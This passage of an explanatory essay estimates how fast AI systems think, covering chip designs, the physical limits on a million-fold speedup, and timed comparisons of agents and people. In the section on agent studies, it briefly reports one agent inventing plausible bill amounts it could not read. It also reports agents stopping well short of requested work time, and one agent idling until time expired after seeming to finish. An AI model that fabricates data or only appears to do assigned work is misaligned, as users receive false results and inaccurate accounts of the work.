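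The estimate leaves out the other operations in each layer and the time signals take to travel. At half the speed of light, a signal covers about 13 metres in 120 cycles. If every result had to travel that far to reach the next set of circuits, the machine would be half as fast. The machine would also need a multiplier for every weight, as the engineer's design does.

This model still could not reach a million-fold speedup at this clock rate. The machine would have to finish a token in 300 nanoseconds, or 423 cycles, which leaves about two cycles for each of the 200 multiplications. Its designers would need a model with far fewer steps in series, or circuits that finish each step much faster.

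Erdil wrote in the same discussion that machines can outpace people. One commenter expected future AI to do everything a company's founder does, from reading tax law to redesigning a product, 10 to 100 times faster than a person, wherever it didn't have to wait for others. Erdil thought something like this could come true, but through greater throughput or better software rather than shorter delays per token. The fast modes are already some evidence against his view about delays, since customers can buy shorter ones for the same model.

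## Language models on chips built for speed

Graphics processors spend nearly all their cycles fetching weights and sharing circuits, rather than on the steps a language model must do one after another. Engineers can recover some of that time by keeping the weights in fast memory on the chip, wiring one model's weights into the silicon, or designing a model that produces many tokens at once. By late 2026 these methods had reached speeds of about 300 to 5,000 times the human baseline. The fastest would still have to run about 200 times faster to reach a million times the baseline.

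### Weights kept on the chip

Cerebras and Groq, two American chip companies, store the weights on the processor, beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, rather than on separate memory chips. This kind of memory is much faster to read but takes up far more silicon per bit.

Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Willison (2024) reports in *28th August 2024* that the chip has 57 times the area of an H100, 4 trillion transistors and 44 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, replied to Willison at 1,833 tokens a second, or 550 times the baseline. In May 2025 Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras at 2,522 tokens a second on Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger Meta model with 400 billion weights. Cerebras published that result beside one of 1,038 for Nvidia's Blackwell processors, so the wafers were only 2.4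 times as fast as the best graphics processors on the same model.

More capable models run slower. In 2026 Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, at close to 1,000 tokens a second. VentureBeat reports that a 500-token response took 5.6 seconds in Artificial Analysis's test. Writing 500 tokens at that speed takes half a second, so the other five seconds were probably spent on reading the prompt and on hidden reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras wafers at up to 750 tokens a second, or 225 times the baseline, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). OpenAI offered this service to selected customers first.

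Nvidia obtained Groq's design through a 20-billion-dollar deal in December 2025 and now builds it into a rack of 256 chips. Artificial Analysis measured the rack at 3,431 tokens a second, or 1,029 times the baseline, on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, the rack handled one request at a time, while the next-fastest service, at 870 tokens a second, was open to other customers. The comparison is therefore unfair, but a test with one request is a good measure of serial speed. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second on the same model, or 3,300 times the baseline.

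Memory bandwidth no longer explains most of the delay in such a machine. The rack's chips can together read 40 quadrillion bytes a second. If every chip held a slice of every layer, at one byte per weight, they could read the whole model in 0.8 microseconds and do the arithmetic for a token in another 0.2. Yet each token took 291 microseconds in Artificial Analysis's test. A message from one chip to the next takes 0.35 microseconds, so a model that needed one message after each of 200 multiplications would spend 70 microseconds per token on messages. The test also used a context of 100,000 tokens, which gave the chips more stored attention results to read.

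This speed requires a lot of silicon. Each Groq chip holds about 500 megabytes, so Gemma's weights alone fill 62 chips, though a single Nvidia Rubin processor could store all the weights in its 288 gigabytes of separate memory. Chieng (2026) calculates in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* that Cerebras needs 59 wafers for Kimi K3, a later model with about 3 trillion weights. At four bits each, those weights take up 1.5 terabytes and would fit in the memory of six Rubin processors.

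Operators can use graphics processors to process the prompt, which they do efficiently, and reserve the expensive wafers for generating the response. Talpade (2026) reports in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* that this division of work yields five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same generation speed.

### One model wired into a chip

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the weights of one model into a chip's circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B. In its own laboratory, Taalas measured more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, or 5,100 times the baseline.

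At that speed the overhead is about 2,000 cycles per neural step, only twice the 1,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares allowed in their 10,000-fold estimate. Their allowance therefore looks reasonable for a chip that a company has built. But they were estimating the speed of human-quality thinking, and an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 falls far short of that quality.

The HC1 is a small chip that draws about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). CNX Software (2026) reports that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth as much power.

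The buyer gives up the ability to change models. Users can adjust how much text the HC1 considers at once and add small sets of extra weights that modify the model's behaviour, but any larger change requires a new chip. beAroundHere notes in *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second* that the weights are also less precise than usual, at three or six bits each. This saves space but can make a model less accurate.

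Larger models would need several chips. *Taalas HC1*, by kaitchup, reports that Taalas simulated such a machine running DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, at about 12,000 tokens a second per user. That would be 3,600 times the baseline, with a far more capable model than Llama 3.1 8B. This is weaker evidence than the HC1's own speed, because a simulation may leave out delays that appear in a finished machine.

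The chipmaker AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas. Nexithon Technologies doubts whether leading models stay in use long enough to justify making chips for them, since new ones appear every few months. If leading models are replaced too soon, the fastest machines will usually run models that are some way behind the best.

### Many tokens in one pass

Diffusion language models run on ordinary graphics processors. They gain speed by starting with a block of random tokens and improving the whole block over several passes, instead of adding one token at a time.

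DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, has 26 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. It works on 256 tokens of an answer in each pass, so one reading of the weights serves them all, much as batching lets one reading serve many users. Google DeepMind's *Blazing fast inference* gives its speed as more than 1,000 tokens a second on one H100, or over 300 times the baseline. According to The Decoder, Nvidia credits the model's speed to arithmetic units no longer sitting idle waiting for memory.

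DiffusionGemma is faster but somewhat less accurate than the standard Gemma 4 model of the same size, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *DiffusionGemma Generates Over 1,000 Tokens Per Second, What Developers Actually Give Up*. On MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, DiffusionGemma scored 77.6 per cent and the standard model 82.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, DiffusionGemma scored 73.2 and the standard model 82.3.

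The best independent measurement of a diffusion model is Artificial Analysis's 1,178 tokens a second for Mercury 2.5, from the company Inception, slightly above the 1,107 in Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. Mercury 2.5's successor, Mercury 3, is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury and runs at 1,068 tokens a second, according to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*. Inception charges only 70 cents per million output tokens for Mercury 3 and rates it at or above the level of Claude Haiku 5.5, so it competes with small models rather than with the most capable ones.

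A diffusion model's token rate also overstates its serial speed. If DiffusionGemma stores each weight in one byte and its 256 tokens together use nearly all the experts, an H100 needs 7.8 milliseconds to read the weights for each pass. That limits it to about 130 passes a second, or 33 for each block of 256 tokens. An ordinary model that writes 200 tokens in a second makes 200 passes in that time, and each can build on the one before. This difference hardly matters for a letter or a web page, but in a long proof, a later line may be wrong until the model has settled an earlier one. The larger drop on hard science questions fits this explanation, but differences in training could also have caused it.

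The table gives the main results for all three methods, again with a component speed ratio of ten million.

| Method | Model | Tokens a second | Times the human baseline | Cycles per neural step | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory (Groq) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 3,431 | 1,029 | 9,700 | Artificial Analysis |
| On-chip memory (Cerebras) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 2,522 | 757 | 13,200 | Artificial Analysis |
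| On-chip memory (Cerebras) | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | 225 | 44,000 | Cerebras |
| Wired-in weights (Taalas) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 17,000 | 5,100 | 2,000 | Taalas |
| Diffusion | Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 353 | 28,300 | Artificial Analysis |
| Diffusion | DiffusionGemma, 26 billion weights | 1,000 | 300 | 33,000 | Google |

### What a million-fold speedup would take

A language model that wrote a million times faster than a person talks would produce 3.3 million tokens a second. That leaves 0.3 microseconds for each token and 1.5 nanoseconds, about two clock cycles, for each of the 200 multiplications in Erdil's example.

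Existing hardware is closer to this speed in bandwidth and arithmetic than the measured speeds suggest. To read Gemma's 31 billion one-byte weights in 0.3 microseconds, a machine needs a bandwidth of 103 quadrillion bytes a second. Three of Nvidia's Groq racks provide more than that. The machine also needs to do about 207 quadrillion operations a second, and a single rack can do 315 quadrillion.

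The delays between chips are much further from what is needed. One message between two Groq chips takes 350 nanoseconds, longer than the 300 allowed for the whole token. A message between two Cerebras wafers takes about two microseconds, in which the million-fold model would have to write nearly seven tokens. Such a model could not be spread over chips with links this slow.

The arithmetic would be difficult even on one chip. To finish the 15 rounds of a multiplication by a matrix 10,000 numbers wide in 1.5 nanoseconds, the chip would need to run at 10 GHz and complete a round every cycle. That would leave no time for signals to travel. A signal at half the speed of light covers only 22 centimetres even in the full 1.5 nanoseconds, which is roughly the width of a Cerebras wafer.

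A different kind of model would relax these limits. One with 20 multiplications in series instead of 200 would have 15 nanoseconds for each, but Erdil notes that models with fewer layers produce worse text. A diffusion model writing 3.3 million tokens a second would have 77 microseconds for a block of 256. With 33 passes per block and 200 multiplications per pass, each multiplication would have about 12 nanoseconds, or 16 cycles on an A100. That is just enough for 15 rounds at one cycle each, if signals took no time to travel. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* suggested a model with a small part that runs very fast while the rest runs more slowly. Such a model would think faster only when the small part could do the work alone.

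### A separate multiplier for every weight

The chip engineer who answered Erdil would give every weight its own multiply-accumulate unit, a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The engineer estimated that doing this for 175 billion weights would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

That estimate is too low by a factor of two. The engineer started from Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations a second, halved it, and divided by the H100's clock rate to get about 564,000 units per chip. But Nvidia's figure applies only when the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero. Halving it gives the ordinary rate of about 990 trillion. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the calculation needs a second halving:

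990 trillion ÷ 2 ÷ 1.755 billion = 282,000 units per H100

175 billion ÷ 282,000 = about 620,000 H100s

The same correction raises the requirement for a brain with 100 trillion synapses from 177 million H100s to about 355 million.

A purpose-built machine could be smaller, because much of an H100 consists of memory and control circuits. A 16-bit multiplier takes 20,000 transistors, according to the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so 175 billion multipliers would need 3,500 trillion. That is the number on about 875 Cerebras wafers, which have the combined area of roughly 50,000 H100s. Less precise weights would shrink the machine further. The HC1 has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or fewer than seven per weight, which is far too few to give each weight an ordinary multiplier. At that density, 175 billion weights would fit on 22 chips, though Taalas has not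 shown that such chips could approach a million-fold speedup.

Erdil's objection about signal distance imagined a machine with 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers, enough for a brain-sized network. By the engineer's original count, the machine would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to cross one kilometre, so a clock signal shared by the whole machine could tick about 300,000 times a second. The engineer had estimated that the brain takes 1,000 steps a second, so even with one step per tick the machine would be only 300 times faster.

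In response, the engineer proposed dividing the machine into about 10,000 optically linked chips with separate clocks and having each cluster of chips compute one layer. A signal would then have to cross only one cluster at a time.

This answers the objection about the clock, but the distance across each cluster still matters. Suppose the 175-billion-weight machine divides its silicon equally among 200 multiplications, and a signal crosses each share of the silicon once at half the speed of light. The table shows the highest possible speed if the arithmetic took no time. It uses Erdil's round figure of 1,000 square millimetres for an H100.

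| Total silicon | Width of the area for one multiplication | Time to cross it | Highest speed, times the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620,000 H100s | 1.8 metres | 12 nanoseconds | 128,000 |
| 50,000 H100s | 0.5 metres | 3.3 nanoseconds | 450,000 |

The hollow optical fibres the engineer suggested carry signals at almost the speed of light, which could at most double these speeds. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances further. Erdil conceded that this might work if the chips ran slowly enough to stay cool, but a machine that thinks a million times faster than people would have to run them fast. The distance signals must travel therefore doesn't rule out speedups far beyond today's, but it makes a million-fold speedup very hard to reach with a model of this size.

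The engineer also said the machine would be pipelined, so each multiplier would start on new input as soon as it finished the old. Cerebras already runs large models this way. Chieng compares the wafers to an assembly line, in which the first wafer runs the first layers and sends its results to the second, and so on until the last wafer produces a token. While one wafer works on a token for one customer, earlier wafers work on tokens for others.

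Suppose each of Kimi K3's 59 wafers takes 10 microseconds to compute its layers and send the result to the next wafer. A token then takes 590 microseconds, so a single customer receives about 1,700 tokens a second, and only one wafer is working at any moment. With 59 customers in the pipeline, all the wafers work at once, which raises total output to 100,000 tokens a second. Each customer still receives about 1,700, because the next token of an answer can't enter the first wafer until the previous token has left the last one.

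The same is true of a machine with a multiplier for every weight. If it handled a single conversation, about one in 200 of its multipliers would be busy at a time. Pipelining would let the owner sell the idle time to 199 other customers but would not make the first customer's answer arrive sooner.

Faster wafers would help only up to a point. According to Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, the wafers in its newest system run up to twice as fast as the previous generation. But 59 messages of two microseconds each take 118 microseconds, which would limit Kimi K3 to about 8,500 passes a second even if the wafers finished their work instantly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the delay in the new system at three microseconds. It believes that this delay and the links' limited capacity prevent Cerebras from dividing a layer's experts among several wafers, which might otherwise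 shorten each pass.

A pipeline can speed up a single answer if the model guesses several tokens ahead, because the guesses can follow one another through the wafers before the first result is known. Cerebras used this method and custom software to reach nearly 1,000 tokens a second on Kimi K2.6.

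## How long AI agents take over whole tasks

A model's writing speed only partly determines how long it takes to do a job. An AI agent is a language model that does a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a program it has just written, and reading the results. Comparing an agent with a person requires timing both from start to finish on the same task. Few researchers have done this, and their results range from agents more than eight times faster than people to agents that take twice as long.

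### People and agents on the same tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, chose 16 office tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and let them use any software they liked. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. On the tasks that people and agents both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time:

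1 ÷ (1 − 0.883) = 8.5 times faster

The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than the freelancers'. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet. The freelancers spent some of their extra time on improvements the instructions didn't require. Two of the three who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent's version worked only on laptops.

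The agents finished sooner because they took 96.4 per cent fewer actions than the freelancers, though each action took about three times as long as a freelancer's. The counts are not quite comparable, because an agent can enter a whole file in one action while a person types a short phrase. But the agents did work differently. They wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while the freelancers clicked through a spreadsheet or a design tool.

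METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives a similar explanation for software work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as "typically several times faster" than people on tasks the agents complete, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't publish the agents' running times because these depend heavily on which company runs the model and how the agent is set up.

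METR's best-known figure, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. An agent with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, but the agent itself might need 20 minutes or five hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks and recorded how long successful people took, but for agents it recorded only how often they succeeded. Time horizons can therefore grow without agents becoming any faster.

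The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks its own are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does such work every day. Estimates can be further off than timings. *APEX-Agents* (2026) is a set of professional tasks written by former bankers, consultants and lawyers. Experts did 96 of the tasks without having seen them before and took 1.37 hours on average. The estimate was 1.70 hours, which is 24 per cent too high. Any speedup calculated from the estimates would be too high by the same percentage.

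Agents were slower than people on ordinary websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, such as booking appointments and applying for jobs, and blocked the final submissions. Human annotators did each task once as a reference, taking a median of 266 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful model, took a median of 593 seconds, 2.2 times as long, and completed only a third of the tasks.

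The annotators had an advantage because they had also prepared the instructions and knew what each task involved. The sites' defences against automated visitors also hindered the agents. But an agent can't easily write one short program to complete a series of unfamiliar web forms, so it has to look at a page, act, wait and look again.

*Realtime-Bench* (2026) compares how quickly people and agents go through that cycle. In games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, so the agents were 3 to 13 times slower. People succeeded in 72 per cent of the games and the best agent in 32 per cent. On web tasks with long instructions and unfamiliar rules, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and people 7 per cent. Agents can read a page of instructions far faster than people, and *Realtime-Bench* suggests that people needed more time to understand the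 rules.

### Failures and retries

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, agents took 88.6 per cent less time than people over all tasks and 88.3 per cent less on the tasks that both completed, so agents giving up early accounts for little of the difference in speed.

AI agents can also take a long time to fail. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of microscope-image analysis, runs that scored below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, while those that scored at least 0.5 took 10. All six agents showed this pattern. Among runs of the same task, longer ones scored neither better nor worse, so the pattern probably arises because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. Researchers who time only the successes leave out many of these hard tasks and may make agents look faster than they are across all tasks.

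Retrying adds time. If each of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts on ClawBench had an independent one-in-three chance of success, it would need three attempts on average, or about 30 minutes, to complete a task that took an annotator four and a half minutes. Real failures are less random. METR reports that on tasks close to a GPT-5 agent's time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where retrying helps.

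In Wang and colleagues' study, freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7 per cent slower than those who used no AI, partly because they had to check and correct the results. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3 per cent faster.

### Where an agent's time goes

The fullest record of agents at work comes from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*. They collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, in their daily work. To complete one request from a developer, the agent called its model 8.8 times and its tools 10.8 times on average. This took 4.3 minutes, with 41 per cent of the time going to the model and 60 per cent to the tools. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, probably because some of the work overlaps.)

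The model's share of the time includes hidden reasoning, which made up 41 per cent of the tokens that Codex produced. It also includes the wait before the first token of each step, while the system queues the request and reads new material. For Codex this wait was about 3.1 seconds. A median step of 184 tokens, at the median speed of 61 tokens a second, took another 3.0 seconds. If the wait stayed the same, writing ten times faster would shorten such a step only from 6.1 seconds to 3.4.

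Tool calls lasting more than a minute were 4 per cent of the total but took up 85 per cent of the tool time. In Codex, three quarters of the recorded tool time went to a tool that agents mostly use to wait for an earlier command to finish, such as a long test or experiment. Nearly a fifth of Codex's tool time was overhead, which includes starting programs and getting permission to run them.

Zhu and colleagues don't count retries separately. A retry needs more writing and usually more testing, so it adds to the shares for both writing and testing. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that tests took 45 to 73 per cent of the time two programming agents spent running commands, but it doesn't report how many of those tests followed a failed attempt.

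With Amdahl's law, these shares give the benefit of a faster model. If tools take 59.8 per cent of the time and the model takes the rest, a model ten times faster speeds up the average request by

1 ÷ (0.598 + 0.402 ÷ 10) = 1.6 times

The request then takes 2.7 minutes instead of 4.3. A model a million times faster would cut that to 2.6 minutes. These figures slightly understate the gain, because some tool calls pass work to another agent, whose model could also become faster.

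Short requests would benefit much more from a faster model. Half of all requests took 38 seconds or less, and the median tool time per request was 0.3 seconds. A request that needs the median 28.8 seconds from the model and 0.3 seconds from tools would finish in about a ninth of the time if the model were ten times faster.

The model's share of the time varies widely between kinds of work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested agents that write and run code against a time limit, and found that tools took 54 to 73 per cent of the time for every model. The smallest model tested, from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrote 127 tokens a second but completed only slightly more steps a minute than the larger Qwen models. The agents in *AgentCgroup* spent 31 to 48 per cent of their time starting up.

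*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found the opposite balance, with the model taking 71 to 98 per cent of the time. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), an agent that operated a computer through screenshots needed more than 40 minutes for one task. Such an agent spent 76 to 96 per cent of its time, depending on the application, calling models to plan and to review its progress.

| Source | Model's share of the time | Whole run faster with a model 10 times faster | Upper limit for any model speed |
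|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 27 to 46% | 1.3 to 1.7 times | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| Zhu and colleagues | 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| *AgentCgroup* | 40 to 45% | 1.6 to 1.7 times | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | 71 to 98% | 2.8 to 8.5 times | 3.4 to 50 times |
| *OSWorld-Human* | 76 to 96% | 3.2 to 7.4 times | 4.2 to 25 times |

The differences mostly reflect what the tools do. A file loads in a fraction of a second, while a set of tests can run for minutes. If the agents that Wang and colleagues timed split their time the way the 43 developers' agents did, a model ten times faster would raise their speed advantage over people from 8.5 times to about 13. A model a million times faster would raise it to only about 14, unless the tools became faster too.

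Agents also wait for people. Over whole sessions, 92 per cent of the developers' recorded time passed between the end of one request and the start of the next. Some developers left sessions open for days, but the share is still 64 per cent when each gap is capped at an hour. With that cap, the model takes 14.5 per cent of the session, so making it ten times faster would shorten the session by only 13 per cent.

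### Working without rest

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. An agent that thought at human speed but worked around the clock would therefore finish a long project 4.2 times sooner.

This gain multiplies any difference in working speed. Suppose a project takes a person 400 hours, or ten working weeks. An agent that works 8.5 times faster needs 47 hours, so running nonstop it can finish in two days. By the calendar it is 36 times faster, so judging by dates alone would overestimate its working speed by a factor of more than four.

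The full factor of 4.2 applies only to long projects that can continue without people. Being able to work at night doesn't help an agent with a task that would take a person an afternoon. People already leave long experiments running overnight, so the agent's advantage is smaller on projects where experiments take up most of the time. An agent that needs an answer from a colleague on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday.

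Agents don't always work for as long as they are asked to. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks and told them how long to work, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task at three different lengths. At the longest length for each task, Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89 per cent of attempts, typically after less than a third of the requested time. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times as long.

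GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions much more closely, ending 63 per cent of its runs within 5 per cent of the requested time. However, in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, it seemed to finish and then paused until the time was up. Stopping early is sensible when a task is complete, and Fable worked longer on open-ended problems. But on one optimisation problem, it stopped after 61 of the requested 150 minutes, although it could have kept improving its solution.

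### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a Claude model had taken less than half an hour to solve a puzzle that people had failed to solve for years. The puzzle concerned elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in encryption and digital signatures. Much of the secure web relies on curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Their designers derived each curve from a starting number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, so some people suspected a hidden weakness.

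The 26 years since publication are about 456,000 times as long as half an hour, but that ratio is weak evidence for a speedup of close to a million-fold. Nobody had worked on the puzzle continuously for 26 years, and many of those who tried were looking for something that did not exist.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the recollection that misled people searching for the origin of the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves. According to this account, an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". A hash function turns text into a number and is impractical to reverse, so the only way to find the sentence would be to guess it, hash the guess and compare the results. Schneier, in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, described the search as a password-cracking challenge with a prize of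 $12,000.

The sentence people were trying to guess did not exist, so guessing a million times faster would not have found it. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), by the cryptographer who had offered the prize, explains how the NSA's program worked. It used the time on the computer's clock to start an ordinary random number generator, then took 20 bytes at a time until it found a seed that gave a suitable curve.

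Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the Anthropic employee who gave Claude the problem did not mention the sentence theory. Claude may have come across the theory in its training data, but it tried another explanation.

Once the right explanation is known, the search is manageable. The clock times all fall in 1997 and 1998, which together contain about 63 million seconds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate after its starting time. Checking that many candidates for every second of the two years means about 116 billion checks, which ordinary computers can easily do. So part of the half-hour was probably spent running a program.

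Claude found the right idea, which is evidence of ability rather than of thinking speed. To measure speed, someone would have to time cryptographers on the same problem without the false recollection. Valsorda reproduced the result and published an account less than two days after Anthropic claimed the prize, but he already knew the answer. If a cryptographer who thought of the clock would have needed an eight-hour day to test the idea, Claude was 16 times faster, or 80 times faster if the test would have taken a 40-hour week.
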